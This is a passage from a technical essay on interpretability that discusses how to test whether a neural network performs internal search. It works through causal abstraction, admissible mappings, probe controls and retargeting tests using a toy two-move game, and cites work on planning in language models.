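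Researchers who had helped to develop distributed alignment search disputed this conclusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). In Sutter and colleagues' summary of the reply, the illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating a swap, and whether they count as illusions depends on how we define causation. The two sides also disagree about how common the problem is in practice.

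The reply is reasonable if the aim is to control the output, because a dormant pathway can do that as well as any other. But the claim that a network searches is about what it does in runs without intervention. Unit d is constant in all of those runs, so the swap gives no evidence that the network uses B1, however often the swap produces the right move.

The illusion and the free labels both depend on putting the network into states that it never enters on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that ordinary swaps often do this too. Suppose a network's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both inside the circle, but replacing the second coordinate of the first point with that of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside. The paper proves that when natural states form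 a region like this, swapping single coordinates will produce a point outside it if we try enough pairs.

Leaving the natural range is sometimes harmless. If we set the left unit of the search-shaped network to 0.5, a value it never has in play, the network still compares it correctly with the right unit. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls the harmful cases pernicious and builds a benchmark with known pernicious interventions to score methods for detecting them.

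## Which mappings should count?

We can test a standard on the two-move game, whether its extra condition applies to the map or to what the claim must predict. Under a good standard, minimax should count as a description of the search-shaped network but not of the lookup network.

### Only linear maps

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, in which every new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. The best argument for this restriction is that a unit in a later layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can respond directly to a value in linear form. It may be unable to use a value that only a complicated function can extract.

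Linear maps have also worked well in practice. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that used them to find variables for arithmetic, factual recall, syntax and game playing in language models, and they know of no pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But they also describe small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that learned to repeat strings of symbols. These networks represented each symbol by a direction and its position in the string by order of magnitude. If a symbol appeared twice, both copies lay along the same line, so a linear map couldn't give each its own coordinate.

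Sutter and colleagues would accept the restriction if a researcher has reason to think that the network stores the relevant values linearly. Their language-model experiments incline them towards that view, but they say they can't justify it formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored above the network's accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of a task.

Linear maps can also be too permissive. Only one hidden unit of the lookup network is active at a time, so a linear map can read off any fact about the position by adding up the units for the positions where that fact is true. Adding up four units gives B1, and adding up eight shows whether the player wins an odd number of endings.

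Reading a value is easier than controlling the output with it, so we also need to try the swaps. So far, the lookup network has gone right whenever any of its three connected units is active. Under that rule, no linear map passes every swap of B1. Some swaps among 0000, 1100 and 1111 should leave the move at left. These succeed only if the swapped part has the same effect on the connected units in all three positions. But then copying that part from 0000 into 1111 can't make the network go right, although minimax requires it to.

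A small change to the output removes this obstacle. Suppose each connected unit adds 10 to a total, and the network moves right if the total is above 7. In play the total is always 0 or 10, so all sixteen moves stay the same. We describe the hidden layer with three coordinates, X, Y and Z, each a weighted sum of the sixteen units. We add thirteen more coordinates to make the map invertible.

| B1, B2 | Number of positions | X | Y | Z | Total |
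|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 9 | 8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 3 | 8 | 8 | −6 | 10 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | −8 | 0 |

The total equals X + Y + Z, even after a swap. X is 8 exactly when B1 is 0, and Y is 8 exactly when B2 is 1. If both are 8, the total is at least 8 and the network goes right, whichever positions we copied them from. Otherwise X and Y add up to at most 11, so the total is at most 5 and the network goes left. The lookup network therefore matches minimax on every swap of B1, B2 or both.

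This map is linear but not a pure rotation, though a rotation is enough for B1 alone. One suitable direction gives a weight of 2 to each unit in the first row of the table, 4 to each in the second row, 0 to each in the third row, and −6 to the unit for 1111.

Allowing only linear maps excludes some absurd algorithms. No linear map can align this network with the algorithm that counts wins, because in that algorithm a higher P sometimes has to push the move right and sometimes left, and a sum with a single threshold can't do both. But whether the restriction separates our two networks depends on a threshold that doesn't affect play, and the modified lookup network, which copies the input bits first, satisfies the restriction without any re-description.

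### What the dispute over probes taught

Interpretability researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable such as B1 from a network's activations. A complicated probe may compute the variable instead of reading it, but a simple one may miss a variable that is there. Sutter and colleagues see the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity in alignment maps. They say the earlier debate produced some useful tools but never resolved this trade-off.

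Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task in which they gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. If a probe does well on arbitrary labels, it has enough capacity to memorise, so its success on real labels is weaker evidence about what the activations encode. Voita and Titov (2020) instead measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. This length increases with the probe's complexity, or with the amount of data it needs. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) compared probes by both accuracy and complexity, without settling on a single probe.

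We can make a control task for the lookup network by replacing B1 and B2 with arbitrary variables that still lead to the correct moves. The three positions where the player goes right have to stay in the second row of the table. We can move each of the other thirteen into any of the three remaining rows, and the same values of X, Y and Z will still work, apart from small adjustments if some rows end up empty. This gives 3^13 = 1,594,323 possible assignments, including the one defined by B1 and B2. We can map the search-shaped network onto at most 27 of them, because it has only four hidden states and positions that share a state must share a row.

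So a control task separates the two networks, which requiring the map to be linear did not do. But the control has to be a good one. If our only control had been the algorithm that counts wins, the linear map would have failed on it and succeeded on minimax, and we would have wrongly concluded that the lookup network runs minimax.

Description length is harder to apply. The map with free labels supplies 48 answers for the lookup network, and would have to supply 3,145,728 if the opponent had ten replies to each move. But the one-line rule "go right if B1 is 0 and B2 is 1" generates all the answers. A map can be short because the algorithm hidden inside it is short. We would have to compare the length of the map with the length of the algorithm we claim to have found, and even then nobody has a principled way to decide how many extra bits a given gain in accuracy justifies.

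### Maps that do the work themselves

A more direct proposal is to exclude mappings that do the computing themselves. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues for this with the example of a waterfall, which we can label as computing good chess moves much as Putnam labelled the rock. To use the waterfall for chess, we would need a fast way to encode a position as a state of the water and a fast way to read a move from the state at the bottom. Aaronson expects that any such procedure would solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that any chess program that consults the waterfall could be replaced by an equally good one that doesn't consult it and uses similar time and memory.

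Complexity theorists had already faced this difficulty. They compare problems by reductions, which are procedures for solving one problem with the help of a solver for another. For problems in the class NP, whose solutions a computer can check quickly, they use reductions that run in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some power of the input size. For the class P, whose problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, such reductions are useless because the procedure can solve the problem without using the solver, so every problem in P would count as one of the hardest. Theorists therefore require a weaker procedure, such as one whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Aaronson concludes that a claim of equivalence between two computations is meaningful only if the translation is too weak to solve either problem.

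By this standard, we should reject the map with free labels because that map makes the comparisons itself. The linear map is harder to judge. It computes X with only a weighted sum, and the network's own threshold does the last step. But the sum is so simple because the network has a separate unit for every position, which makes every question about the position easy to answer. Aaronson makes a related point about factoring, which would be trivial if numbers were written as lists of their prime factors.

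The game is also too small for the usual definition of "too weak". It has only sixteen positions, so any map takes a fixed amount of work. Aaronson considers the same objection for chess on an ordinary board, where perfect play might take around 10^60 steps, which is technically a constant. He answers that growth rates have usually explained practical difficulty anyway. But to use a growth rate, we must decide how the problem grows. Aaronson's example is the question of whether 432,150 is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself). This question belongs to a family that people find hard, about large numbers in general, and also to an easy family, about large numbers that end in 0.

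We could enlarge the two-move game by adding replies, moves or turns. With ten replies to each move, X would be a sum over more than a million units, while the search-shaped network would still store B1 in a single unit. A limit on how many activations a map may combine would then distinguish the two networks. But it would also exclude values that a trained network spreads over many units, and researchers allowed rotations to include such values.

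A shorter version of the complexity argument appears in the forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*. It replaces the rock with the integers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and argues that somebody has to run the computation first to find the mapping. A commenter objected that the finished mapping is inert, so any activity must be in the rock. The author replied that writing down an answer doesn't change where the work took place. Whatever this means for consciousness, the author has the better case for search, because the mapping would require new computation for every new position. Another commenter correctly noted that ruling out some mappings doesn't tell us what computation is, but we can rule them out without having a definition of computation.

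### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that any mapping shows implementation, but they require a good explanation to predict new cases. Their reasons are practical. Researchers observe only a small sample of what a system does, they often want to predict how it will behave after further training, and most tasks don't have sharp boundaries.

Their example is a child who can do the hierarchical equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she checks each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. This prediction works only if the new pictures reach the part of her mind that holds "same" or "different". A contrived mapping gives us no reason to expect that they will, but a simple one sometimes does. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped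 predict how a language model would handle variants of a task, such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

This proposal ties the standard to something we want, but it leaves open which new cases matter. In the two-move game, we could allow draws and enter each one as 0.5, which adds 65 positions. The search-shaped network makes the minimax move in 58 of them and the original lookup network in 55, while a player who always went left would get 45. The lookup network does so well because its units respond partly to positions that resemble their own. The version that needs a total above 7 gets only 47. Generalisation to draws therefore favours the search-shaped network, but the margin again depends on the threshold.

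Testing on new cases also can't rule out the failure mentioned earlier, in which an alignment breaks on the next input. Suppose we add an input that numbers the games, and a network chooses the minimax move through game n and the worse move after that. Every swap in the first n games will match an algorithm that ignores the number, but the alignment will fail at game n + 1. This can happen even if the map is simple.

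A limited set of inputs can also mislead us about the games we have already seen. If we test the search-shaped network only on positions where the two left endings are equal, an algorithm that sets B1 to l2 and ignores l1 will pass every test. It misdescribes the network, which uses both endings. In position 0111, the algorithm goes left and the network goes right.

We can reduce the problem by stating the conditions under which an explanation holds, such as "when both left endings are equal". This makes the prediction correct, but the explanation still omits the influence of l1. With an artificial network, we can do better by changing each input separately and intervening on parts that the mapping ignores. If the number of the game can change the move, it must do so through some of the weights, which we can find in a small network. Nobody can test every ignored part of a language model in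 every state, so researchers still need assumptions about how trained networks work, and they should state them.

### Physical, mechanistic and semantic conditions

Philosophers of computation have proposed stricter definitions of implementation. Anderson and Piccinini's central condition in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* is physical-computational equivalence. As a system runs, its physical states must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational states they map to. They intend this condition to exclude arbitrary groupings like Putnam's.

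We can apply the condition to activations if we treat the four endings as part of the computation. The lookup network's mapping fails the condition because the units for 0000 and 0100 both map to the state where B1 and B2 are 0. We can learn whether the player wins the second ending from which unit is active, but not from the computational state. The modified lookup network's mapping also fails, because the copied bits 00 and 01 both map to B1 = 0. The search-shaped network's mapping meets the condition because each of the network's four hidden states corresponds to a different combination of B1 and B2.

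This may be too strict, because trained networks usually keep a good deal of information that a given algorithm doesn't need. In their reply to Miłkowski in *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, Anderson and Piccinini offer a partial answer by allowing one system to carry out several computations, with some of its physical variation relevant to one but not to another. We could therefore set leftover information aside if it is separable from B1. In the modified lookup network it isn't, because we need both copied bits to work out B1.

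The same reply contains a rule close to Aaronson's. For what the reply calls a strong description, the system has to do all the computing itself, without help from devices that encode its inputs or read its outputs. The reply doesn't require this for implementation in general, so a system may satisfy the reply's main definition even if nobody could use that system as a computer.

Piccinini's earlier mechanistic account instead defined computing by what certain mechanisms do, and required them to work on states that we can specify without mentioning any particular material. Corey Maley objects that, however we interpret this requirement, the account either counts too many things as computing or leaves out supposed natural cases such as neural computation. The requirement also wouldn't distinguish our two networks, because both consist of the same kind of arithmetic.

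Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* discusses at length the semantic view that a system computes only if its states represent something. Rescorla's *A Theory of Computational Implementation* rejects this as a general rule, since an elevator controller can follow its program without representing anything, but he thinks that some programs do require representation. He imagines two physically identical machines running Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, one in a society that writes numbers in base 10 and the other in a society that uses base 13. Given the numerals 115 and 20, both produce 15, which is the correct remainder in base 10. In base 13, however, the numerals stand for 187 and 26, so the remainder should be 5, but the machine's answer stands for 18. Rescorla concludes that only the base-10 machine implements the method.

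This fits the way programmers talk about adding or dividing numbers. It is less helpful for hidden units, because no society has decided what they stand for. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions for representation: a state must carry information about something, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent that thing. The four lookup units for positions that begin with 11 carry information about B1, but the network doesn't use that information, so they fail the second condition. The left unit of the search-shaped network meets all three conditions equally well whether we say that it represents the value of going left or "both left endings are wins". And if a state gets its meaning from its role in an algorithm, we have to know the algorithm before we can appeal to the meaning.

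### Different mappings for different purposes

Some philosophers accept that a system implements many computations but deny that this makes it trivial to say that it implements a particular one. Gottlob Frege gives the example of a pile of playing cards, which is both one deck and fifty-two cards. Counting is still meaningful because a question about the pile normally makes clear what to count. Similarly, once we have fixed how to group and label a system's states, whether the system follows a given algorithm is an empirical question. Sprevak's observation that different types of computer need incompatible conditions also supports this approach.

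The weak point is the choice of labels. If we choose them after seeing the results, we can build the answers into them. Even when we choose them first, the verdict depends on the choice. The lookup network with the threshold of 7 fails if we have agreed to use groups of units and passes if we have agreed on weighted sums. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict moves in the sixteen positions. It does matter to an engineer who wants to reverse the network's preference, because the lookup network contains no single comparison to reverse.

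Pluralists also need to know when two mappings really differ. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, answer this for methods that represent a concept by a block of several coordinates. Such methods may recover the block without determining the coordinates inside it, so two trained models can describe the same block differently. They proved that these differences are harmless. If we re-describe each block in any invertible way and rearrange the coordinates, every constructive abstraction that gives each concept its own block survives, as long as we keep track of which block belongs to which concept. Any other invertible change breaks at least one such abstraction.

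They illustrate the second half with two binary variables, x1 and x2. We replace x1 with a variable that records whether the two differ, and keep x2. This loses no information, and we can still translate every intervention. But setting x1 to 0 now means copying x2 into the new variable, and reading x1 requires both variables, so the concept no longer has a block of its own. The re-description of the equality circuit, which replaced the final answer with a record of whether two variables agreed, mixes blocks in the same way, so by this standard it isn't a harmless change of notation.

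The theorem doesn't specify which blocks to start with. If we start from single units, X in the lookup network counts as a mixture, but so does nearly every rotation of a trained network. A mixture can also leave a particular abstraction intact, for example when the same quantity enters two coordinates and cancels out. In a small experiment on synthetic data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between independently trained models, and the interventions had roughly the intended effects.

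### Which restrictions work together

Linearity and the information condition together rule out much more than either does alone. Suppose the map must be linear and the swapped part must carry the value of B1 and nothing more about the position. X fails the second requirement because it has different values for 1100 and 1111, and no other part could meet both. If the swapped part depended only on B1, copying it from 0000 would change the activations by the same amount in 1100 and 1111. The connected units are inactive in both positions, so the network would then make the same move in both, whereas minimax with the same swap goes left in 1100 and right in 1111.

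The modified lookup network also fails, because no weighted sum of l1 and l2 is the same for 00, 01 and 10 but different for 11. The left unit of the search-shaped network meets both requirements. Without the linearity requirement, the map with free labels would count, and so would X without the information condition.

The dormant pathway described earlier would still pass, because it is a single direction that carries B1 and nothing else. To exclude it, we must also check that swaps leave the network in states it reaches in ordinary play. In a large network, researchers can test all these conditions only approximately, and a flexible map may satisfy them on the training data by memorising. Control tasks and new inputs help detect such maps.

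Some choices remain matters of judgement. A trained network will rarely hold B1 alone, so researchers have to decide how much extra information to tolerate. Nobody has shown how much accuracy should justify a more complicated map, or which new inputs a fair test must include. Using a linear map assumes that networks store values linearly, and the recurrent networks that repeat strings show that this assumption can be wrong. Researchers can at least make these choices before they train the map, when they don't yet know which choice would give them the algorithm they hope to find.

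## What must a claim of internal search specify and test?

Limiting which mappings are allowed stops researchers from finding an algorithm that the mapping itself supplied, but it doesn't help if the algorithm is vaguely defined. "This network searches" could refer to many different procedures, and on some readings it is true of almost any network.

### Optimisation from outside and from inside

One popular definition of optimization does not depend on a system's inner workings. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, checks how far the square of the guess is from 2, adjusts the guess and repeats. If we overwrite the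 guess midway, the program still reaches the same answer. Colliding billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because if we nudge one, they come to rest somewhere else.

Flint applies this definition to whole physical systems, such as a team of builders and their materials. NicholasKees and janus point out that, applied inside a network, the definition would seem to include the image classifier mentioned earlier. But Flint says that a feed-forward network that identifies faces is not an optimizing system. These views are compatible, because the classifier does the narrowing but doesn't recover from disturbances. If we overwrite its activations halfway through, the later layers have no general tendency to restore the original label.

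But we can't define internal search by also requiring the network to recover from changes to its internal values. In position 0011, the search-shaped network goes right. If we set its left unit to 1, it goes left, and no later step corrects this. Causal abstraction tests even rely on the output changing with the value we set. Anyone claiming that a network searches therefore has to specify which changes should alter the result and which should not. The square-root program should reach the same answer from a new guess, but if we replace the 2 in its objective with a 3, it should find the square root of 3.

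In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski divides optimisation into two types. A selection process tries out options, gets feedback on each and outputs one of them. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path and can't go back to try another. A chess program does both. It chooses each move by examining many that it will never play, but it can't take back a move once it has played it in a real game.

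Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers only selection. Demski doubts that this is obviously the right choice, because a control process might also pursue the wrong target powerfully. A network that doesn't search therefore isn't necessarily safe. He also admits that the boundary between selection and control is unclear. We could describe a thermostat as choosing between "up" and "down", but an ordinary thermostat never calculates what the other choice would lead to, so there is no score for the rejected option that we could change.

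Selection covers very different methods. Gradient descent keeps one candidate and repeatedly modifies it, while binary search starts with the whole range and discards half of what remains at each step. Other methods generate many candidates at random and keep the best. The steps can include generating, evaluating, comparing, eliminating, merging and selecting. Some of these are interchangeable, since merging two candidates, for example, can amount to modifying one and eliminating the other. A definition that allowed every combination of these steps would cover all the examples, but it would not help a researcher decide what to look for in a network.

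A loose definition also includes choosing the most likely next word. A language model scores every word in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring word often becomes the output, so there are options, scores and a choice. However, the network only computes the scores, and separate software picks the word. The network also may not compute a word's score by working out what would follow from choosing it. In the search-shaped network, by contrast, the left move's score depends only on the endings that move can lead to. For a claim about choosing actions, describing what the scores measure is therefore more informative than stating that the highest one wins.

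### Search in a fixed number of steps

A network that computes its answer in a single pass can't repeat a loop until it finds a good option. Any search has to be unrolled, with separate layers for each round of the loop. One might object that an unrolled search is only a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb.

The two-move game shows why this is hard to settle. Minimax in this game is equivalent to a single Boolean formula: go right if (l3 and l4) and not (l1 and l2). Hardly anyone would call this formula a search, even though it contains the values of the two moves, B1 (l1 and l2) and B2 (l3 and l4), and compares them. We can also write the formula as a list of the cases in which the player goes right: 0011, 0111 or 1011. These cases correspond to the three units that connect to the output in the lookup network. The two networks therefore correspond to two ways of writing the same formula,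 and only the shorter one has separate parts for the values of the two moves.

Whether a network has such parts matters more than whether we call it a search. If the opponent has ten replies to each move, the short formula still has two values and one comparison, but the list grows to 1,023 cases. The search-shaped network also represents the values of both moves on the same scale. If we copy the left unit's activation from position 1100 into the right unit in position 0110, the right move gets a value of 1 and the network goes right. We would have no reason to expect this exchange to work in a collection of unrelated rules.

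In larger networks, the difference between search and heuristics may be one of degree. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023) describe plans to train small transformers to find paths through mazes, and place some of their hypotheses on a continuum between the two. A model with fewer layers than the path has steps must consider several steps at once. It might treat everything between two forks as one step, a shortcut that a search could use.

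NicholasKees and janus point out that unrolling can also force a model to learn the same evaluation several times, because a transformer's layers don't usually share weights and each layer that evaluates options needs its own copy. Finding several copies of an evaluator is therefore not evidence against search.

### Naming the parts

A claim of search should specify the candidates, the evaluator that scores them and the rule that selects one. In the search-shaped network, these are the two moves, the two hidden units and the final comparison.

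Unless researchers define the search they claim to have found, anything relevant to the task can seem to be evidence of it. NicholasKees and janus discuss a study that used probes to read concepts such as king safety from the chess network AlphaZero. They warn that a king-safety probe may instead respond to something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces on the board. Even if the probe does detect king safety, a network can represent that concept without comparing any moves.

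Naming the parts also limits what we can conclude from a negative result. A network might search over threats that any good plan must deal with, rather than over moves. If a probe for candidate moves finds nothing, this is evidence against a search over moves in a form the probe can detect, but not against search in general.

Evidence for the claim must also show that the network uses these parts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, even though the model doesn't need to plan. The paper therefore says that a model plans only if it internally represents a future word or concept, and that representation causes it both to produce the word or concept later and to write a context that fits. For instance, a representation of "accountant" should make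 the model write "an" instead of "a" beforehand.

A model may not use information that can be decoded from it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could decode an upcoming rhyme at the end of the previous line in models from three families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at that position when it wrote the rhyme.

These conditions are still weaker than search. A model could settle on "accountant" immediately and write a suitable sentence without ever considering another word.

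### Networks that should fail

Once researchers have fixed the class of maps, they should check how well the same method does on a network that can't contain the algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They deliberately didn't correct for the many comparisons in the standard analysis, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any explanation that an interpretability method finds in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

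An untrained network is the obvious control. Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to align such networks with an algorithm, and the alignment failed only when they tested the maps on new names. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends resetting only part of the network, shuffling labels, permuting inputs and testing partly trained versions. These controls don't need many runs. If a trained network beats all 20 randomised ones, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

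The test needs a control even when the map is fixed and simple. Suppose we exchange l2 and l3 at the input of the search-shaped network, so that its left unit reads l1 and l3 and its right unit reads l2 and l4. Neither unit now computes the value of a move, and the network makes the wrong move in four of the sixteen positions. We still treat the left unit as B1 and try the 24 swaps that should change minimax's move. The network gives minimax's answer in 20 of them, but in eight of these it was already going left before the swap, so the swap did not change its move. If we count only the swaps that change the network's move as predicted, its score falls to 12 out of 24. The original network scores 24 by either method.

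Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar control on features, learned components of a model's activations that each tend to respond to one concept. When the model failed to write "an" before a word such as "accountant", boosting the features for the planned word often helped, whereas boosting random features did not. However, switching off random features sometimes reduced performance. Many kinds of damage can make a network fail, so breaking a behaviour is weaker evidence than producing the specific change the algorithm predicts.

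The swaps that should change the output need their own score, but we also have to check the others. In the original lookup network, let the four units for positions that end in 11 stand for B2. Of the 72 swaps of B2 that should change the move, 63 succeed, because these four units include all three that connect to the output. But 15 of the other 184 swaps change the move when they shouldn't. For example, if we copy B2 from 0011 into 1100, the network goes right, while minimax stays on the left because both moves now have a value of 1.

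The corresponding group for B1 failed every swap that should have changed the move, but a researcher who tested only B2 might conclude that the lookup network almost runs minimax.

### The option that the network rejects

If a network selects by comparing scores, we should be able to change its choice by raising the score of an option it rejected. A network can fail this test even if it responds correctly when we lower the score of its preferred option. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, and a network goes left unless the left move scores below 5. Lowering the left score from 6 to 2 makes it go right, as a search might. But raising the right score from 3 to 10 has no effect, because the network evaluates only the left move.

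In the two-move game, 96 single-value swaps should change the move. Half lower the value of the chosen move, and half raise the value of the rejected one. The search-shaped network changes its move in all 96 cases.

With three or more options, we can also check which one replaces the winner. If the scores are 9, 7 and 2 and we lower the 9 to 0, a search should choose the option that scored 7. A network with a fixed fallback might choose the one that scored 2.

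*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that partly meets this standard. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet, representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when researchers suppressed the features for that word, it wrote a line ending with "habit". So the model had an alternative available. To show that it compares the two words, researchers would also need to find what scores them and check that raising the score for "habit" makes the model choose it.

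### Rival algorithms

A positive result for search is less informative if nobody has tested other algorithms in the same way, because incompatible algorithms can pass the same test, as they did for the small XOR network. The alternatives tested should include a lookup table and any heuristic that would perform well on the task.

In the two-move game, a player could count the winning endings on each side and go right only if there are more on the right. This rule makes the same move as minimax in 14 of the 16 positions. In the other two, 0001 and 0010, both moves have a worst-case value of 0, so the rule never picks a move with a lower worst-case value. A network could therefore play perfectly against the toughest opponent without computing a minimum.

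Swaps can distinguish the two procedures. In position 1101, we replace what the network stores about the left side with what it stores about the left side in 0000. The counting player now has no wins on the left and one on the right, so it should go right. Minimax has a value of 0 on both sides, and with this tie it should go left. The search-shaped network goes left, as minimax should.

Dynamic programming is harder to distinguish from minimax. It solves small subproblems first, stores their values and reuses them. In the two-move game, it would compute B1 and B2 and compare them, exactly as minimax does. The methods differ only in larger games where two moves can lead to the same later position. A simple tree search evaluates that position once for each route, while dynamic programming stores a single value. If changing one stored value changes the scores of both moves, this favours dynamic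 programming. Some people would call both methods search, but researchers should specify which one they are claiming, because this intervention would affect them differently.

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should start with specific candidate algorithms. They asked a version of the language model Llama-3.1 about paths through a small tree of rooms and compared its layers with two standard searches. Breadth-first search explores all the rooms at one distance before going further, while depth-first search follows one route to its end before trying another. For each layer, they treated the two rooms with the most similar representations as a search step. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search and 24% matched depth-first search.

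This is evidence against those two algorithms if each layer carries out one step. A network that performs several steps in one layer, or stores them in some other form, could also get a low score. The comparison relied on similarity between representations and didn't test the effect of changing them.

### New problems and the range of the claim

A network that has learned a general procedure should solve problems that weren't in its training data. tilmanr and colleagues proposed testing maze models on mazes of other sizes, mazes made by a different method and open fields without walls. They planned to train the models on mazes without loops, which have only one path between any two points that doesn't double back. A model that looks for the shortest path and one that accepts any path will give the same answer in such a maze, but they can give different answers in a maze with loops.

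Failure on a larger problem is harder to interpret. In these mazes, each square has its own symbol, so a model trained only on small mazes wouldn't know the symbols for the extra squares. A network with a fixed number of layers may also have too few layers for the steps a larger problem requires. A network that searches four moves ahead could still fail on problems that need eight. A claim of search should therefore state a depth, and researchers should test within and beyond that depth.

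The claim should also say which inputs it covers, because a network may not always use the same procedure. Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on short programming tasks. They found that it switched between planning a later piece of code and improvising, sometimes from one prediction to the next. Saying without qualification that this model plans would therefore be too broad, even if every example supporting the claim were correct.

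The researchers also included a "can't say" category for unclear results. If the supposedly planned word already appears in the prompt, the model may be attending to the earlier copy. If an intervention makes the model produce nonsense, the disappearance of the planned word doesn't show much. The researchers left these cases out of their measurements. This is sensible, but a report should include the number of excluded cases, since a method that can classify only a few easy cases supports a narrower claim.

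### From search to internal optimisation

For search to count as internal optimisation, the network must also represent the objective it uses to score options, and changing that representation must change its choices. Flint calls a system retargetable if a very small change gives it a new target that it reaches as well as it reached the old one.

The search-shaped network doesn't clearly have such a representation. Reversing its comparison changes the procedure, and none of its activations stores the goal of winning.

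We can add an objective by giving each ending one of four colours and having the network store a target colour. An extra layer sets l1 to 1 if the first ending matches the target, and does the same for the other endings. The rest of the network works as before. If we change the stored target from red to blue, the network should make the minimax move for blue endings in all 256 arrangements of colours.

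Most of these arrangements don't test whether the network responds to a change of target. The correct move is right for the red target in 15 arrangements and for the blue target in 15 others, so changing the target should affect only 30 moves. A network that ignored the change would still make the correct move in 226 of the 256 arrangements, or 88.3%. We should score the 30 separately, as we did with the swaps.

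Retargeting alone doesn't prove that a network searches. A lookup table with 1,024 entries could store the correct move for every arrangement and target, so it would also respond correctly when we changed the target. A better test is to use a target that the network never had during training. If only three of the four colours had been targets, the table would have 768 entries and none for the fourth colour, but a network that compares the colour of each ending with the target could still succeed.

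It also matters whether researchers change the prompt or the model's internal representation. In the maze task, the prompt states the destination, so a model that heads for a new destination in the prompt may only be following instructions. One of the researchers mentions the opposite possibility, a model that learns to go to the top right corner because the destination happened to be there in training. Changing the destination in the prompt could expose that mistake, but to show that the corner is an internal objective, researchers would have to find its representation, change it and see whether the model goes somewhere else.

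A failed attempt at retargeting doesn't rule out search. In the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one commenter suggests that a model might generate only ten plans and choose the best. It would then make most of the important decisions while generating the plans. If all ten serve the old goal, a model given a new objective can only choose the least unsuitable one. The commenter also points out that A* relies on an estimate of the remaining distance, which may also need to change when the goal does.

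The post's author replies that some estimates work for any goal. In a maze, for example, we can estimate the distance to any destination by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. The author also expects a search to call itself on smaller problems, each with its own temporary target. Changing a temporary target should alter the route but not the final destination, whereas changing the overall objective should alter both. A retargeting experiment therefore needs to check where the system ends up, not just whether its next step changes.

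### Testing the two networks

These tests apply to both the search-shaped network and the lookup network. For the lookup network, the result depends on whether we use groups of units or the weighted sums that work when the output needs a total above 7.

| Test | Search-shaped network | Lookup network, groups of units | Lookup network, weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps that should change the move | 96 of 96 | 63 of 96 | 96 of 96 |
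| Swaps that should not change it | 416 of 416 | 401 of 416 | 416 of 416 |
| Raising the value of the rejected move | 48 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Swapped part carries only the value of the move | yes | no | no |
| Correct moves in new positions with draws | 58 of 65 | 55 of 65 | 47 of 65 |
| Stored objective that we can change | no | no | no |

The swaps are enough to reject the groups of units, but not the weighted sums. We can reject the weighted sums because they also carry information about the position, or because they fit more than a million arbitrary assignments of values equally well. A researcher who planned only the first three tests would have no reason to prefer the search-shaped network. Both networks have exactly four inputs, so neither can play a larger game unless we build a new version of it.

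None of the tests on the original sixteen positions can distinguish minimax from the player who only checks whether both endings on each side are wins. The 65 new positions with draws provide some evidence, because the search-shaped network agrees with minimax in 58 of them and with the other player in 53. Minimax is therefore the better description, but it isn't exact. A claim that the network runs minimax is correct for the original sixteen positions but needs exceptions once it includes draws.

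## What is the evidence of search in game-playing networks?

Games suit this question because their rules define the available moves exactly, and strong conventional programs can work out which move is best. Most of the evidence comes from two networks, one that plays chess and one that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

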